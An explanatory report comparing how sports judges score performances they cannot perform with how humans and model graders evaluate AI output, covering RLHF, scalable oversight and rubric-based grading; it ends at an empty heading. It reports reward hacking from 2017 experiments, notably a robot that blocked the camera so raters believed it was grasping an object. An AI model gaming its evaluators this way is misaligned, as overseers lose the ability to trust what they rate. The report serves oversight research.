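# What judged sports can teach about evaluating AI behavior that evaluators cannot produce themselves

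## How does a judged sport turn a performance into a score, and what has this to do with AI?

In a judged sport, such as gymnastics, figure skating, diving or freestyle skiing, officials decide the result by marking what they saw rather than by timing it or counting goals. Hardly any of them could perform what they are marking. They mark each performance against a rubric (a written list of criteria, with the points that each one adds or removes), and a formula turns their marks into a score.

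People who train AI systems are in a similar position. AI companies shape their models partly by having people rate the output, and in some fields the output is now better than anything the rater could have produced. In this report, "evaluator" means a sports judge, a human rater or a model that grades another model.

### What one jump is worth

Gymnastics and figure skating both split the score into difficulty, which depends on what the athlete attempted, and execution, which depends on how well the athlete carried it out. The difficulty score comes from a published table or formula. According to *Judging the judges* on the Olympics website, every artistic gymnast starts with an execution score of 10 and loses points for faults such as bent legs or a fall, while a separate panel adds up the listed values of the hardest moves in the routine.

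Skating divides the work similarly. *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026), an economics paper on bias among skating judges, describes the procedure. A technical panel of three identifies each element, such as a quadruple flip or a level 3 spin, and this determines the element's base value. The panel also flags technical errors, such as a jump landed short of full rotation. Nine judges, who do not decide what the element was or how hard it is, each grade its quality with a whole number from −5 to +5.

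Mikhail Shaidorov of Kazakhstan, who won gold at the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan, did a quadruple flip (a jump with four turns in the air) in his free skate. The flip has a base value of 11.00 points. The nine judges gave it grades of 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. The rules drop the highest and lowest grades to limit the effect of any one stray or partisan judge. Without one 3 and one 2, the other seven grades add up to 18, and their average is 18/7 = 2.57. This kind of average is called a trimmed mean. On a jump, each grade point is worth a tenth of the base value, here 1.10 points, so the judges added 2.57 × 1.10 = 2.83 points. The jump scored 11.00 + 2.83 = 13.83.

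Two other skaters did the same jump that evening with very different results. The figures come from *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), the official score sheet of the International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport.

| Skater | Nine grades | Trimmed mean | Points from the judges | Total for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilia Malinin | 4, 4, 5, 4, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.29 | +4.71 | 15.71 |
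| Mikhail Shaidorov | 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.57 | +2.83 | 13.83 |
| Yuma Kagiyama (fell) | −5, −5, −5, −4, −5, −5, −5, −5, −5 | −5.00 | −5.50 | 5.50 |

Malinin, an American who had not lost a major competition since 2023, had the best flip of the three but finished eighth overall, after what Michigan Public (2026) described as a shocking series of stumbles and falls. Most of the points he lost were for difficulty. His program included a single Axel, worth 1.10, and a double loop, worth 1.70, and its base values totaled 67.62, compared with 99.79 for Shaidorov's.

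That 99.79 is about half of Shaidorov's 198.64 points for the free skate. The judges' grades on the twelve elements added only 14.89. The remaining 83.96 came from three marks, each out of 10, that every judge gives the whole program for composition, presentation and skating skills. The formula trims and averages these marks, then multiplies them by a fixed factor. So the judges have plenty of influence, but they never have to work out how many points a quadruple flip should be worth relative to a triple, because the people who wrote the table did that in advance.

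The technical panel's work and the judges' work are not fully separate. Shaidorov's quadruple Lutz, a jump with a base value of 11.50, landed a quarter of a turn short. It kept its full base value, but judges are supposed to give a lower grade when the panel flags a jump this way, and all nine gave negative grades. The jump scored 8.05, less than the 10.74 he got for a clean triple Axel. If the panel had found it more than a quarter but less than half a turn short, its base value would have dropped by 20%, to 9.20. A larger shortfall would have made it count as a triple Lutz, with a base value of 5.90. Liu and Shen point out that the panel's calls affect the execution score both by setting the value of each grade and by influencing which grades the judges choose.

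Freeski halfpipe uses almost none of this. Skiers go down a long channel of snow, doing tricks above its walls, and each judge gives the whole run a single mark from 0 to 100. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) lists the five criteria that judges are supposed to weigh: execution, difficulty, amplitude (roughly, height), variety and progression. The guidelines also allow some personal preference. In one published result, six judges gave a run 93, 93, 90, 94, 90 and 92. Dropping the 94 and one of the 90s leaves an average of 92.00, and nobody can tell from that number how much was for difficulty and how much for execution. Shaidorov's free skate, by comparison, produced 135 marks (nine judges each marked twelve elements and gave three program marks), plus the technical panel's calls.

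### Training a model on human verdicts

An AI rater records even less than a halfpipe judge does. In human feedback training (usually RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback), the rater typically compares two outputs and picks the better one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method relies on people's preferences because nobody can write down an exact formula for what people want from a model, so the preferences have to stand in for one.

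The classic demonstration is from 2017, and by the standards of AI it is ancient history, but it shows the mechanism better than anything more recent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated robot to do backflips. They ran a loop:

1. The robot moves, at first at random, and the software records it.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The person can also call a tie, or say that the clips are impossible to compare.
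3. The software fits a second model to these verdicts. This is the reward model, and its job is to predict which clip a person would prefer.
4. The robot's controller practices by trial and error, with the reward model's output as its score. Fresh clips go back to the person.

The reward model assigns a number, $\hat{r}$, to every moment of a clip. Adding up those numbers over the clip gives a total, $R$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

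$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the two clips' totals are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is 50%. If clip 1 is ahead by one point, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the numbers until these predictions fit the choices people made. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Nobody tells the reward model what a backflip is, so it has only the pattern of preferences to learn from.

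OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour of human time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip. OpenAI described the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and the same is true of much of figure skating.

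The researchers did the evaluating here themselves, and one of their stated aims was to handle tasks where a person, like a skating judge, can recognize the right behavior without being able to demonstrate it. Skating judges give absolute scores, but the researchers chose to compare pairs of clips because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring each one. On the study's more routine tasks, contractors did the rating, with one or two sentences of instruction and three to five seconds per answer. A sports final would require more careful judging, but this was enough for simple simulated robots, where training on 700 human answers per task got nearly the same results as training on the true score.

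In the same work, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless identical volleys. This happened when the researchers collected all their feedback at the start and then stopped updating the reward model. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent had moved on to behavior that no person had rated. In another case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, and raters approved because it appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues for depth, which gave the evaluators a better view.

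Researchers then extended the method from robots to text. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters preferred the trained models' summaries to the original human-written ones. A rater can still check a summary against the post it summarizes, but the method runs into trouble when raters can't check the output.

### When the rater falls behind

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argued that as AI improves, models can take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. Leike, one of the researchers on the backflip experiment, expected human feedback training to start failing roughly when tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. That failure may be hard to notice. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the reward model learns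 what people approve of, so where approval and actual quality differ, training favors approval. A model that sounds confident but is wrong can therefore score well.

In a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said that hired raters could usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good. That is no longer true in the harder subjects. *ScienceArena* (2026), a test built from recent science olympiads, recruited olympiad medallists to grade open-ended answers. Two of Google's Gemini models, given the same task, came within one point of the medallists' total in every comparison. Few of the people who rate chatbot answers for a living could write or grade those solutions.

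Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. When the term was introduced in 2016, it meant supervising a model well with limited time and attention. It now usually means the problem of making human feedback work on systems smarter than people, which is how *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses it. Most proposals give the evaluator AI help. In Leike's example, a model writes an entire code base, far too much for a person to check for subtle bugs. A second model then points to one line and gives an input that makes it fail, and the person only has to confirm the failure. In another proposal, debate, models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge.

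How far this extends is an open question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who tested four oversight games. They found that debate worked best when the supervised system was stronger than its supervisor by a fixed margin, but that all four games worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

### An analogy with a precedent

Leike compared sport with AI evaluation in the December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, using sport as evidence for the general principle that evaluating something is easier than producing it. The essay argues that any sport worth watching has to be easy enough to evaluate that the audience can follow it, and hard enough to play that the best players stand out. The 2023 talk repeats the point, saying that there would be no professional athletes if people couldn't tell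 who was playing well.

But Leike's examples are football, chess and the video games StarCraft and Dota, which all have a winner or a running tally that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the play. Skating has no such thing. *Rubric Constrained Figure Skating Scoring* (2025) makes the contrast with a ball going through a hoop: to an untrained eye, nothing visible in a skating program settles how many points it should get. This makes judged sports a harder case for Leike's principle, and a closer match for AI output that comes with no answer key. (Some researchers have turned the comparison around and had models do the judging. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (2026) asked models to grade skating elements from −5 to +5 and dives from 0 to 10.)

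This is still only an analogy, and a practice that works in skating could easily fail elsewhere, so each practice needs evidence from both settings. The analogy fits poorly in at least three places. First, the basic form of human feedback training has no technical panel, so one person's single verdict has to cover what the model attempted, whether it succeeded and how well the result reads. Second, nine judges can see a skater fall, but a bug in a code base may not show until someone runs the code. Third, mistakes differ in scale. A skating judge's mistake affects one skater's score on one evening. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did and the reward model scored the rest, so any mistake it had picked up from its raters could be repeated thousands of times, and the agent could learn from each repetition.

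## Can people judge well what they cannot do themselves?

Most gymnastics judges could not do the routines they mark, but nearly all international judges are former gymnasts, according to *Judging the judges*, a statistical study by Mercier and Heiniger. Some sports require this background. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) reports that dressage judges in Germany must first have won medals as riders, and that judo in France has similar requirements. So even if a gymnastics panel marks an Olympic final well, this is weak evidence that people can judge something completely unfamiliar to them.

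An evaluator may be able to perform a skill now, may have performed an easier version of it in the past, or may have practice at judging it. Many sports judges have more than one of these advantages, which makes it hard to tell which one explains how well they judge. The difference matters for evaluating AI because a rater with a mathematics degree might be much better at checking a new research proof than a rater who gave up mathematics at sixteen, even though neither could write one.

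### Gymnasts who don't judge and judges who can't vault

In 2012 Pizzera tested whether judges mark a skill more accurately if they can do it themselves. In a video test, 58 judges marked 31 gymnasts doing the same skill on the balance beam. According to Pizzera's later review, each video had a reference score, which came from detailed video analysis and from expert judges who could use replays and slow motion. Pizzera measured each judge's accuracy by how close their marks were to these scores.

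Judges who could do the skill were significantly more accurate than judges who could not. This difference explained 26% of the variance in the judging scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. After accounting for it, general gymnastics experience, viewing experience and judging experience explained no more of the variance.

This result may mean that people judge a skill less well when they can't do it themselves, but the study's design allows other explanations. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* (Raab and Araújo, 2019) notes that the judges were regional and that they reported on a questionnaire whether they could do the skill. Judges who can still do a beam skill may also be younger or have trained more recently under the current rules.

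The result also failed to repeat on the vault. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*, a review, describes a later study in which Pizzera and colleagues showed 35 judges videos of vaults. Judges with a higher license level were more accurate. Judges who could do the vault looked at somewhat different parts of the gymnast's body but were no more accurate than judges who couldn't. I think the two studies together make it plausible that being able to perform a skill helps people judge it, but they don't establish this, and the benefit probably depends on the skill.

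*Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, by Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, separated doing from judging more clearly. It compared 23 licensed judges who had never been able to do a handspring vault with 23 sports students who could do one but had never judged. The judges had about eight years of experience on average. Everyone scored the same 20 vaults from 0 to 8. The two groups ranked the vaults in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). The students' scores were about one point lower on average.

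The two groups seem to have reached similar rankings in different ways. Nine measurements of each vault, such as take-off speed and the angle at which the gymnast met the vaulting table, predicted the judges' scores well and the students' scores less well. The students gave higher scores to vaults whose whole movement resembled a model handspring. Nine measurements are a lot for only 20 vaults, so this part of the result is shaky, but it makes sense that people who had studied the judging guidelines would attend to the details in them.

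This is somewhat encouraging for judges who can't do what they mark. But the judges had some basic gymnastics experience, and a handspring vault is much simpler than an Olympic routine. The experiment also had no group with neither kind of experience. It had no independent correct score either, so both groups could have made the same mistake and still agreed in their rankings.

*Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* reports a similar comparison in figure skating. Judges and skaters who had passed the same level of skating test and had similar experience with the double Axel graded the quality of jumps. Both groups were off by about one grade on average, so being a judge brought no measurable advantage among people with this skating background.

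Watching a lot of sport seems to help less than playing or officiating. In *Foul or dive?*, Renden, Kerstens and colleagues (2014) asked people to watch football tackles and judge whether the player who fell had been fouled or was pretending. Referees were right 72.2% of the time and skilled players 72.0%, while guessing would get about half right. Fans who used wheelchairs, and so had little experience of playing, were right 61.1% of the time, and novices 57.4%. Similarly, in a pole-vaulting experiment in Pizzera's review, judges and athletes were about equally good at spotting rule violations at the bar, and spectators were worse.

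The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Pizzera and Raab collected data on 370 officials in four sports and found that the kind of experience that mattered varied by sport. Years of watching were the better predictor of performance for soccer referees. For trampoline judges, years of judging were the best predictor, and years as an athlete also helped. But the researchers measured performance with written exams and forms that observers and coaches filled in, so I would trust the experiments more.

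There is also direct evidence that doing a movement can help a person recognize it. Raab and Araújo describe an experiment in which people learned an awkward way of walking, with their arms out of step with their legs, while unable to see themselves. Afterwards they were better at recognizing that walk in displays of moving dots, and those who had learned it best also recognized it best. One explanation is that the brain uses some of the same processes to watch a movement as to make it. That explanation doesn't obviously apply to checking a proof or a contract. Someone who has written many proofs may still be better at checking them, but because they know where proofs tend to go wrong.

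### How much do trained judges catch?

Expert judges can outperform novices and still miss most errors. *Judging the judges' performance in rhythmic gymnastics* (Flessas, Mylonas and colleagues, 2014) tracked the eye movements of 10 international, 10 national and 10 novice judges as they assessed two videos of the Greek national team, each showing five gymnasts performing together. The international judges outperformed both other groups, but even the best of them reported only about 40% of the true errors.

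Novices did worse even though they spent more time than the other judges watching the video and looking directly at the errors they detected. This fits poorly with Mercier and Heiniger's summary of earlier research, in which they write that novices miss errors because they look down at their scoring sheets more often. The international judges may have known better what to expect, or made better use of their peripheral vision.

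A judge who misses 60% of the errors can still rank gymnastics routines correctly. If the judge catches 40% of the faults in every routine, then on average they will record four faults in a routine with ten and two in a routine with five, and the cleaner routine will still win. But one missed error can make a whole mathematical proof worthless, however many other steps the evaluator has checked correctly, and one missed security hole can do the same to a program. An error rate that is tolerable in gymnastics could therefore be too high for evaluating this kind of AI output.

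More recent evidence also favors experienced judges. *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 international judges of aerobic gymnastics with 26 judges who held a Chinese national license. The international judges averaged 14.5 years of judging experience, compared with 2.0 for the national judges. Everyone watched 60 three-second clips twice, once to score execution and once to score difficulty. The international judges were more accurate by 8 percentage points on execution and 10 points on difficulty, and they were no slower.

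The international judges were also older, about 40 on average compared with 26. Yin and colleagues compared judges by license level, not by their ability to do the moves, but it seems unlikely that the older group did better because more of its members could still do them. Practice at judging, or better selection of judges, is a more natural explanation.

Mercier and Heiniger found that gymnastics judges' execution marks were closest to the panel's median for the best routines, even though the best athletes' skills are furthest from the judges' own. This is probably because execution judges look for faults, and a nearly perfect routine has few faults to disagree about. Raters of AI output may also agree closely about a polished answer in which none of them can see a fault, but the answer may still be wrong.

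### What does it mean to judge well?

All of these accuracy figures depend on someone's decision about the correct score. Gymnasts lose points for bent legs because the rules require a deduction, and a different rulebook could set a larger deduction or none. There is no fact about what the routine deserved, independent of the rules, that could prove the rulebook wrong.

Even under a fixed rulebook, researchers can't look up the true score, so Mercier and Heiniger used the median of all the marks available for a routine. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) also produces scores from video reviews after a competition, but the reviewers sometimes agree on a score through discussion and may know the original judges' marks. Mercier and Heiniger point out that a judge who looks wrong may be accurate if the rest of the panel is not.

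Yin and colleagues faced the same problem. Three international judges set the correct answers for their clips, and the researchers threw out clips on which the three disagreed. The researchers warn that the international judges in the experiment may have scored higher partly because they shared scoring conventions with the judges who set the answers. In live competition, judges often disagree even about difficulty, which is supposed to be the more mechanical part of the score. *Accuracy in judgment the difficulty score in elite rhythmic gymnastics individual routines* (2015) covers 288 routines, each scored by four judges, who failed to agree on 40% of the difficulty elements.

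Who counts as a good judge can depend on the standard used. According to Mercier and Heiniger, the FIG insists that someone who ranks every gymnast correctly but is always too strict is a bad judge, because they are not applying the rules properly. The students in the handspring experiment fit this description fairly well, since they ranked the vaults much as the judges did but scored them about a point too low by the judges' standard.

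Their harshness wouldn't matter for human feedback training, because a rater who takes a point off everything still prefers the same output in each pair. Under the reward model's formula, the predicted preference also stays the same if both outputs' scores drop by one point.

$$\frac{e^{R_1-1}}{e^{R_1-1}+e^{R_2-1}} = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

The factor $e^{-1}$ appears in every term and cancels. So a person who would be a poor gymnastics judge could still be a good rater of pairs, as long as their ranking is right.

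Raters can all agree on a ranking of AI outputs and still be wrong. A program that deletes the wrong files is faulty even if nine experts approved it, and a proof with a gap is incomplete even if a panel accepts it unanimously. In judged sports, by contrast, the panel's verdict comes close to defining the correct score.

Judging sports and evaluating AI both involve matters of fact and matters of taste. Whether a skater landed a quarter of a turn short is a physical fact, and a camera can show that the panel got it wrong. Some AI output, such as a wedding speech, is largely a matter of taste. But the outputs that evaluators most need to check, such as code, medical advice and scientific results, mostly have a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the evaluators' opinions. Agreement between raters is useful evidence of accuracy for these outputs, but raters can agree and still be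 wrong.

### Is it easier to find a flaw than to avoid one?

Leike based his case for optimism on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. In the handspring experiment, people who had never been able to do the vault could still rank vaults sensibly, which fits that idea. Finding the specific error in a long, plausible AI answer is a more demanding test.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects such answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, including Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Experts had confirmed which answers were sound and had described the error in most of the flawed ones. The researchers then asked people and models to decide whether an answer was flawed and to name the flaw. The table gives the share of flaws that each named correctly.

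| Material | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasons | 26% | 40% |
| Legal reasoning | 59% | 82% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 85% | 82% |

The medical result is the most worrying. A single clinician named the error in about a third of the flawed answers and also had trouble telling which answers were flawed. On F1, a measure of how well someone picks out the correct answers (1 is perfect), the clinician scored 0.55 and the best model 0.94. Of the 222 answers, 62 were correct, so a person who called every answer correct would have scored 0.44.

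The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and the errors were ones that models had really made. The correct verdicts came from several clinicians, so people could find these errors when more of them looked. Evaluators did much better on surgery, perhaps because they marked the answer one sentence at a time and the human result combined three clinicians' votes. The legal figures are less certain because the sample was small.

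None of this directly tests whether checking answers is easier than producing them, because the same people did not do both. The clinician might have found answering the questions even harder. The experts were also working in their own fields, so they were better placed than a rater who faces output beyond their ability. If a clinician misses most of the errors in medical answers, a rater with no medical training will probably miss more.

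The models in the comparison, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are well behind today's best, so the gap between people and models on these tasks is probably wider now. That may help evaluators who use a model as an assistant, but it also means the work they have to check is harder.

Recchia and colleagues had no human results for their science and mathematics questions, so they instead gave o3 both the flawed solution and a correct one and asked it to describe the first error. It agreed with the people who wrote the solutions 79% of the time in science and 91% in mathematics. The best results without the correct solution were 69% and 87%. The differences are modest, but like Pizzera's balance beam result, they suggest that knowing how to do something properly makes it easier to see what went wrong.

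Convention also plays a part in science. Even with a correct solution for comparison, o3 agreed with Recchia and colleagues about the first error in only 79% of cases. Some of the disagreement was probably o3's mistake, but Recchia and colleagues also attributed it to real ambiguity about where an error begins. The best description of a flaw is still partly a matter of judgment, even if the correctness of the final answer is a plain fact.

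### Reasons and consequences that the evaluator cannot see

Everything that counts toward a gymnast's score happens in front of the judges, but they may still miss it. Mercier and Heiniger cite an experiment in which still rings judges made systematic errors that depended on where they sat. In the rhythmic gymnastics study, the international judges failed to report errors they had a clear view of. Because the evidence is visible, a better seat, a replay or more judges can help.

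A person who rates an AI's answer often has less to go on. The rater sees the answer and perhaps some written reasoning, but not the computation that produced them. That reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right. In the third row of the table, every argument reached the correct verdict on a program but failed to identify what was wrong or right about it. Human experts identified the flaw in only 26% of these arguments, and the best model did so in 40%. Recchia and colleagues caution that the experts often disagreed with each other on these arguments, so some of the low score may come from ambiguous cases.

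An evaluator who looked only at the verdict would have passed all of these arguments. That would be fine in gymnastics, where a cleanly landed vault earns the marks regardless of what the gymnast was thinking. But someone evaluating an AI system usually also wants to know whether it will be right next time, and a good answer reached through bad reasoning is weak evidence that it will be.

Consequences are even harder to judge. A vault is over when the gymnast lands, but a treatment plan that will cure the patient can look no more sensible at first than one that will cause harm six months later. A rater who has to choose between them right away can only judge how good they look.

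## Do detailed rubrics help judges score what they could not do?

A gymnastics rubric breaks the question of how good a routine was into smaller ones, so a judge rarely has to answer it directly. The smaller questions include whether the gymnast's legs were straight, whether she reached a full handstand and how many times she turned before landing. A trained observer can answer these without being able to do the routine.

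It is hard to measure how much detailed rubrics improve judging in sport, because a governing body usually changes its rules for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. In the handspring experiment, students who had never judged ranked the vaults almost as the licensed judges did, so a rubric may not be necessary for ranking simple skills. A rubric probably matters more when the performances are complex, or when judges in different places need to give the same score for the same routine. AI researchers can test rubrics more directly by having evaluators grade the same kind of output with and without a rubric.

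### Why gymnastics gave up the perfect 10

Before 2006, a gymnast could not score more than 10, however hard the routine was. Judges started from a value based on the routine's difficulty and took off points for faults. At the 2004 Olympics, officials set the starting value of Yang Tae-young's parallel bars routine a tenth of a point too low, and Yang finished third in the all-around final, less than a tenth behind the winner. After the 2005 World Championships, the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) gave difficulty and execution separate scores and separate panels. Execution is still scored out of 10, but difficulty has no upper limit. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2020) traces the new system to the judging controversy at the 2004 Games.

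Another drawback of the old ceiling was that once two gymnasts had both reached the top starting value, a harder routine could not earn either of them more. Now it can, as long as the rulebook has a value for the extra difficulty. The vault table in *Women's Artistic Gymnastics*, the Code of Points for 2025–2028, gives a plain handspring vault a value of 1.60. With a half turn before landing it is worth 2.00, with a full turn 2.60, and with two and a half turns 4.00.

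Gymnastics judges deduct a full point for a fall, but much less for many other execution faults. The judges' recording sheets in *Women's Artistic Gymnastics* include deductions of 0.1 for movements without enough amplitude and 0.1 or 0.2 for poor posture of the head, shoulders and trunk. Checking for each of these faults is a much narrower task than judging how good a routine was, though a judge still has to decide how much amplitude is enough.

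The women's code runs to more than 170 pages and still doesn't cover everything. In a March 2026 newsletter, FIG (2026) gave judges directions on specific situations from 2025 competitions, to use as guidelines for similar performances. So the people who maintain one of the most detailed rubrics in sport still decide what it should cover partly by watching gymnasts compete.

### Specific items and broad marks

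Figure skating judges use specific and vague criteria in the same program. For each jump or spin, the guidelines list good features, such as speed during a spin, and faults, such as a fall. Under the older scale described in *Rubric Constrained Figure Skating Scoring*, every good feature added half a point to the grade, and the deduction for a fault depended on its severity. But for each of the three program marks, a judge must sum up several minutes of skating in a single number.

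The vaguer marks seem to leave more room for bias. In Olympic winter sports, judges have tended to favor athletes from their own countries more when marking a more subjective aspect of the performance, though this evidence predates skating's current scoring system. The judges also seemed to adjust their favoritism to an event's stakes and scrutiny, which suggests that some of it was deliberate. If so, specific criteria may help partly by making a dishonest mark harder to defend. That benefit matters less for AI, where the usual worry is an honest rater who can't tell whether an answer is right.

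### Do judges really score execution separately?

Splitting a score into parts works only if judges can keep the parts separate. Morgan and Rotthoff (2014), in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score*, found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines received higher execution marks, even though a separate panel scored difficulty. They called this difficulty bias. *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks* (2023) reports that World Aquatics, which governs diving, also warns its judges about this bias.

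Rotthoff repeated the analysis on 1,239 performances from the 2013 World Championships. One version compared each gymnast's performances with their own on other apparatus, so that the best gymnasts couldn't produce the pattern just by being better at everything. The bonus for harder routines remained for women but not for men. For women, the estimated bonus was largest for routines about two-thirds of a standard deviation harder than average, and shrank beyond that.

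This may not be bias. Gymnasts choose their own routines, and someone who is especially good on the bars will probably attempt a harder routine there and also perform it more cleanly. Comparing her bars routine with her beam routine doesn't remove this problem. Rotthoff acknowledges that the best test would assign difficulty at random, which no competition will do. But men choose their routines too, and their scores showed no such pattern. Some bias among the women's judges seems plausible, particularly because execution judges have usually seen a routine before, or at least the warm-up, and know how hard it is.

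Attempts to automate skating scores ran into a related problem. A program can predict a skater's technical score fairly well by recognizing which jumps the skater attempted, without judging how good any of them were, because the base values vary much more than the points from the judges' grades. In Rai and Kovashka's *Rubric Constrained Figure Skating Scoring*, a baseline that used no video and just added up the published values of the listed elements had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the real scores. Five earlier systems that did use the video had correlations between 0.57 and 0.70.

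Their own system looked up the difficulty and used the video only to judge quality, by comparing each element with the text of the skating rubric. It reached 0.84. Rewriting the rubric in simpler language also improved its scores. The researchers then marked 56 elements in the videos by hand to check where the system's attention fell. It peaked on one of the skater's elements 59% of the time, but on the element it was supposed to be grading only 2% of the time. Peak attention is a rough measure of what a model uses, but this result still makes it hard to trust the system's explanation of any single grade.

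The same thing could easily happen with a model that grades AI output. If longer or more ambitious answers tend to be better, a grader can agree well with experts overall even if its scores depend little on whether the reasoning is sound. To detect this, researchers have to compare answers of the same length and ambition, or check the grader's verdicts on individual criteria.

### How rubric grading works in AI

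HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, is the best-known example of rubric grading in AI. It contains 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on the benchmark. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

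Physicians also graded answers themselves on a smaller set of 34 shared criteria, so we can measure how often they agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts. Physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but they said yes 77% of the time, and two people who said yes at random that often would agree about 65% of the time ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 0.65$). In the original HealthBench study, the model judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

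Only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others. Most was specific to the case. Physicians usually agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the physicians' own votes to measure quality. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. So rubric writers could remove a little of the disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but most of it would probably remain.

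In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) took the idea of small questions much further. They asked models to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and split the task into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. Each rubric is a tree. The top item is the whole paper, the branches are its main contributions, and the lowest items are narrow enough that an expert who knows the paper can check one in under 15 minutes. Each branch's score is a weighted average of the items below it.

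One author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so the researchers built a model judge that could do it for about $66. The judge scored 0.83 against human verdicts on F1, the accuracy measure from the medical test in the last section, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. That was good enough to be useful in 2025, and today's models would probably do better.

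Smaller checks have also found reasonable agreement on individual items. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the researchers and a model judge agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items.

### Training a model on a rubric

A rubric can also replace the human preferences in human feedback training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually after reading a reference answer. In the simplest version, a model judge checks every criterion, and the answer's reward is

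$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria worth 1.0 each, three important ones worth 0.7 each, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. Suppose a model applies the formula correctly, shows its working and uses the patient's data properly, but recommends the full 780, about five times the reference dose, with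 no warning. It meets one essential criterion and two important ones, so it scores $(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7)/5.3 = 0.45$, almost half the marks.

This is a weakness of any rubric that only adds up points. Adding up points suits gymnastics, but a rubric for medical advice, code or proofs needs a way to fail an answer for one serious error. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by having the judge read the rubric and then give the whole answer a single rating, which at least lets the judge do this.

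They compared several ways of training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| What the model judge used to score answers during training | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No rubric and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
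| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric were about equally useful on their own, and using both was somewhat better. HealthBench uses rubrics, so it may favor models trained with them. But Gunjal and colleagues found a gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where this bias isn't a concern. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

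The most direct evidence on evaluators judging work beyond their own ability comes from weak model judges. Gunjal and colleagues showed judges of different sizes pairs of answers, one approved by a practitioner and one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. The rubric helped every judge score the approved answer higher, and it helped the smallest judges most. So a good rubric can apparently give a weaker evaluator some of its writer's expertise.

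### Do rubrics beat an overall judgment?

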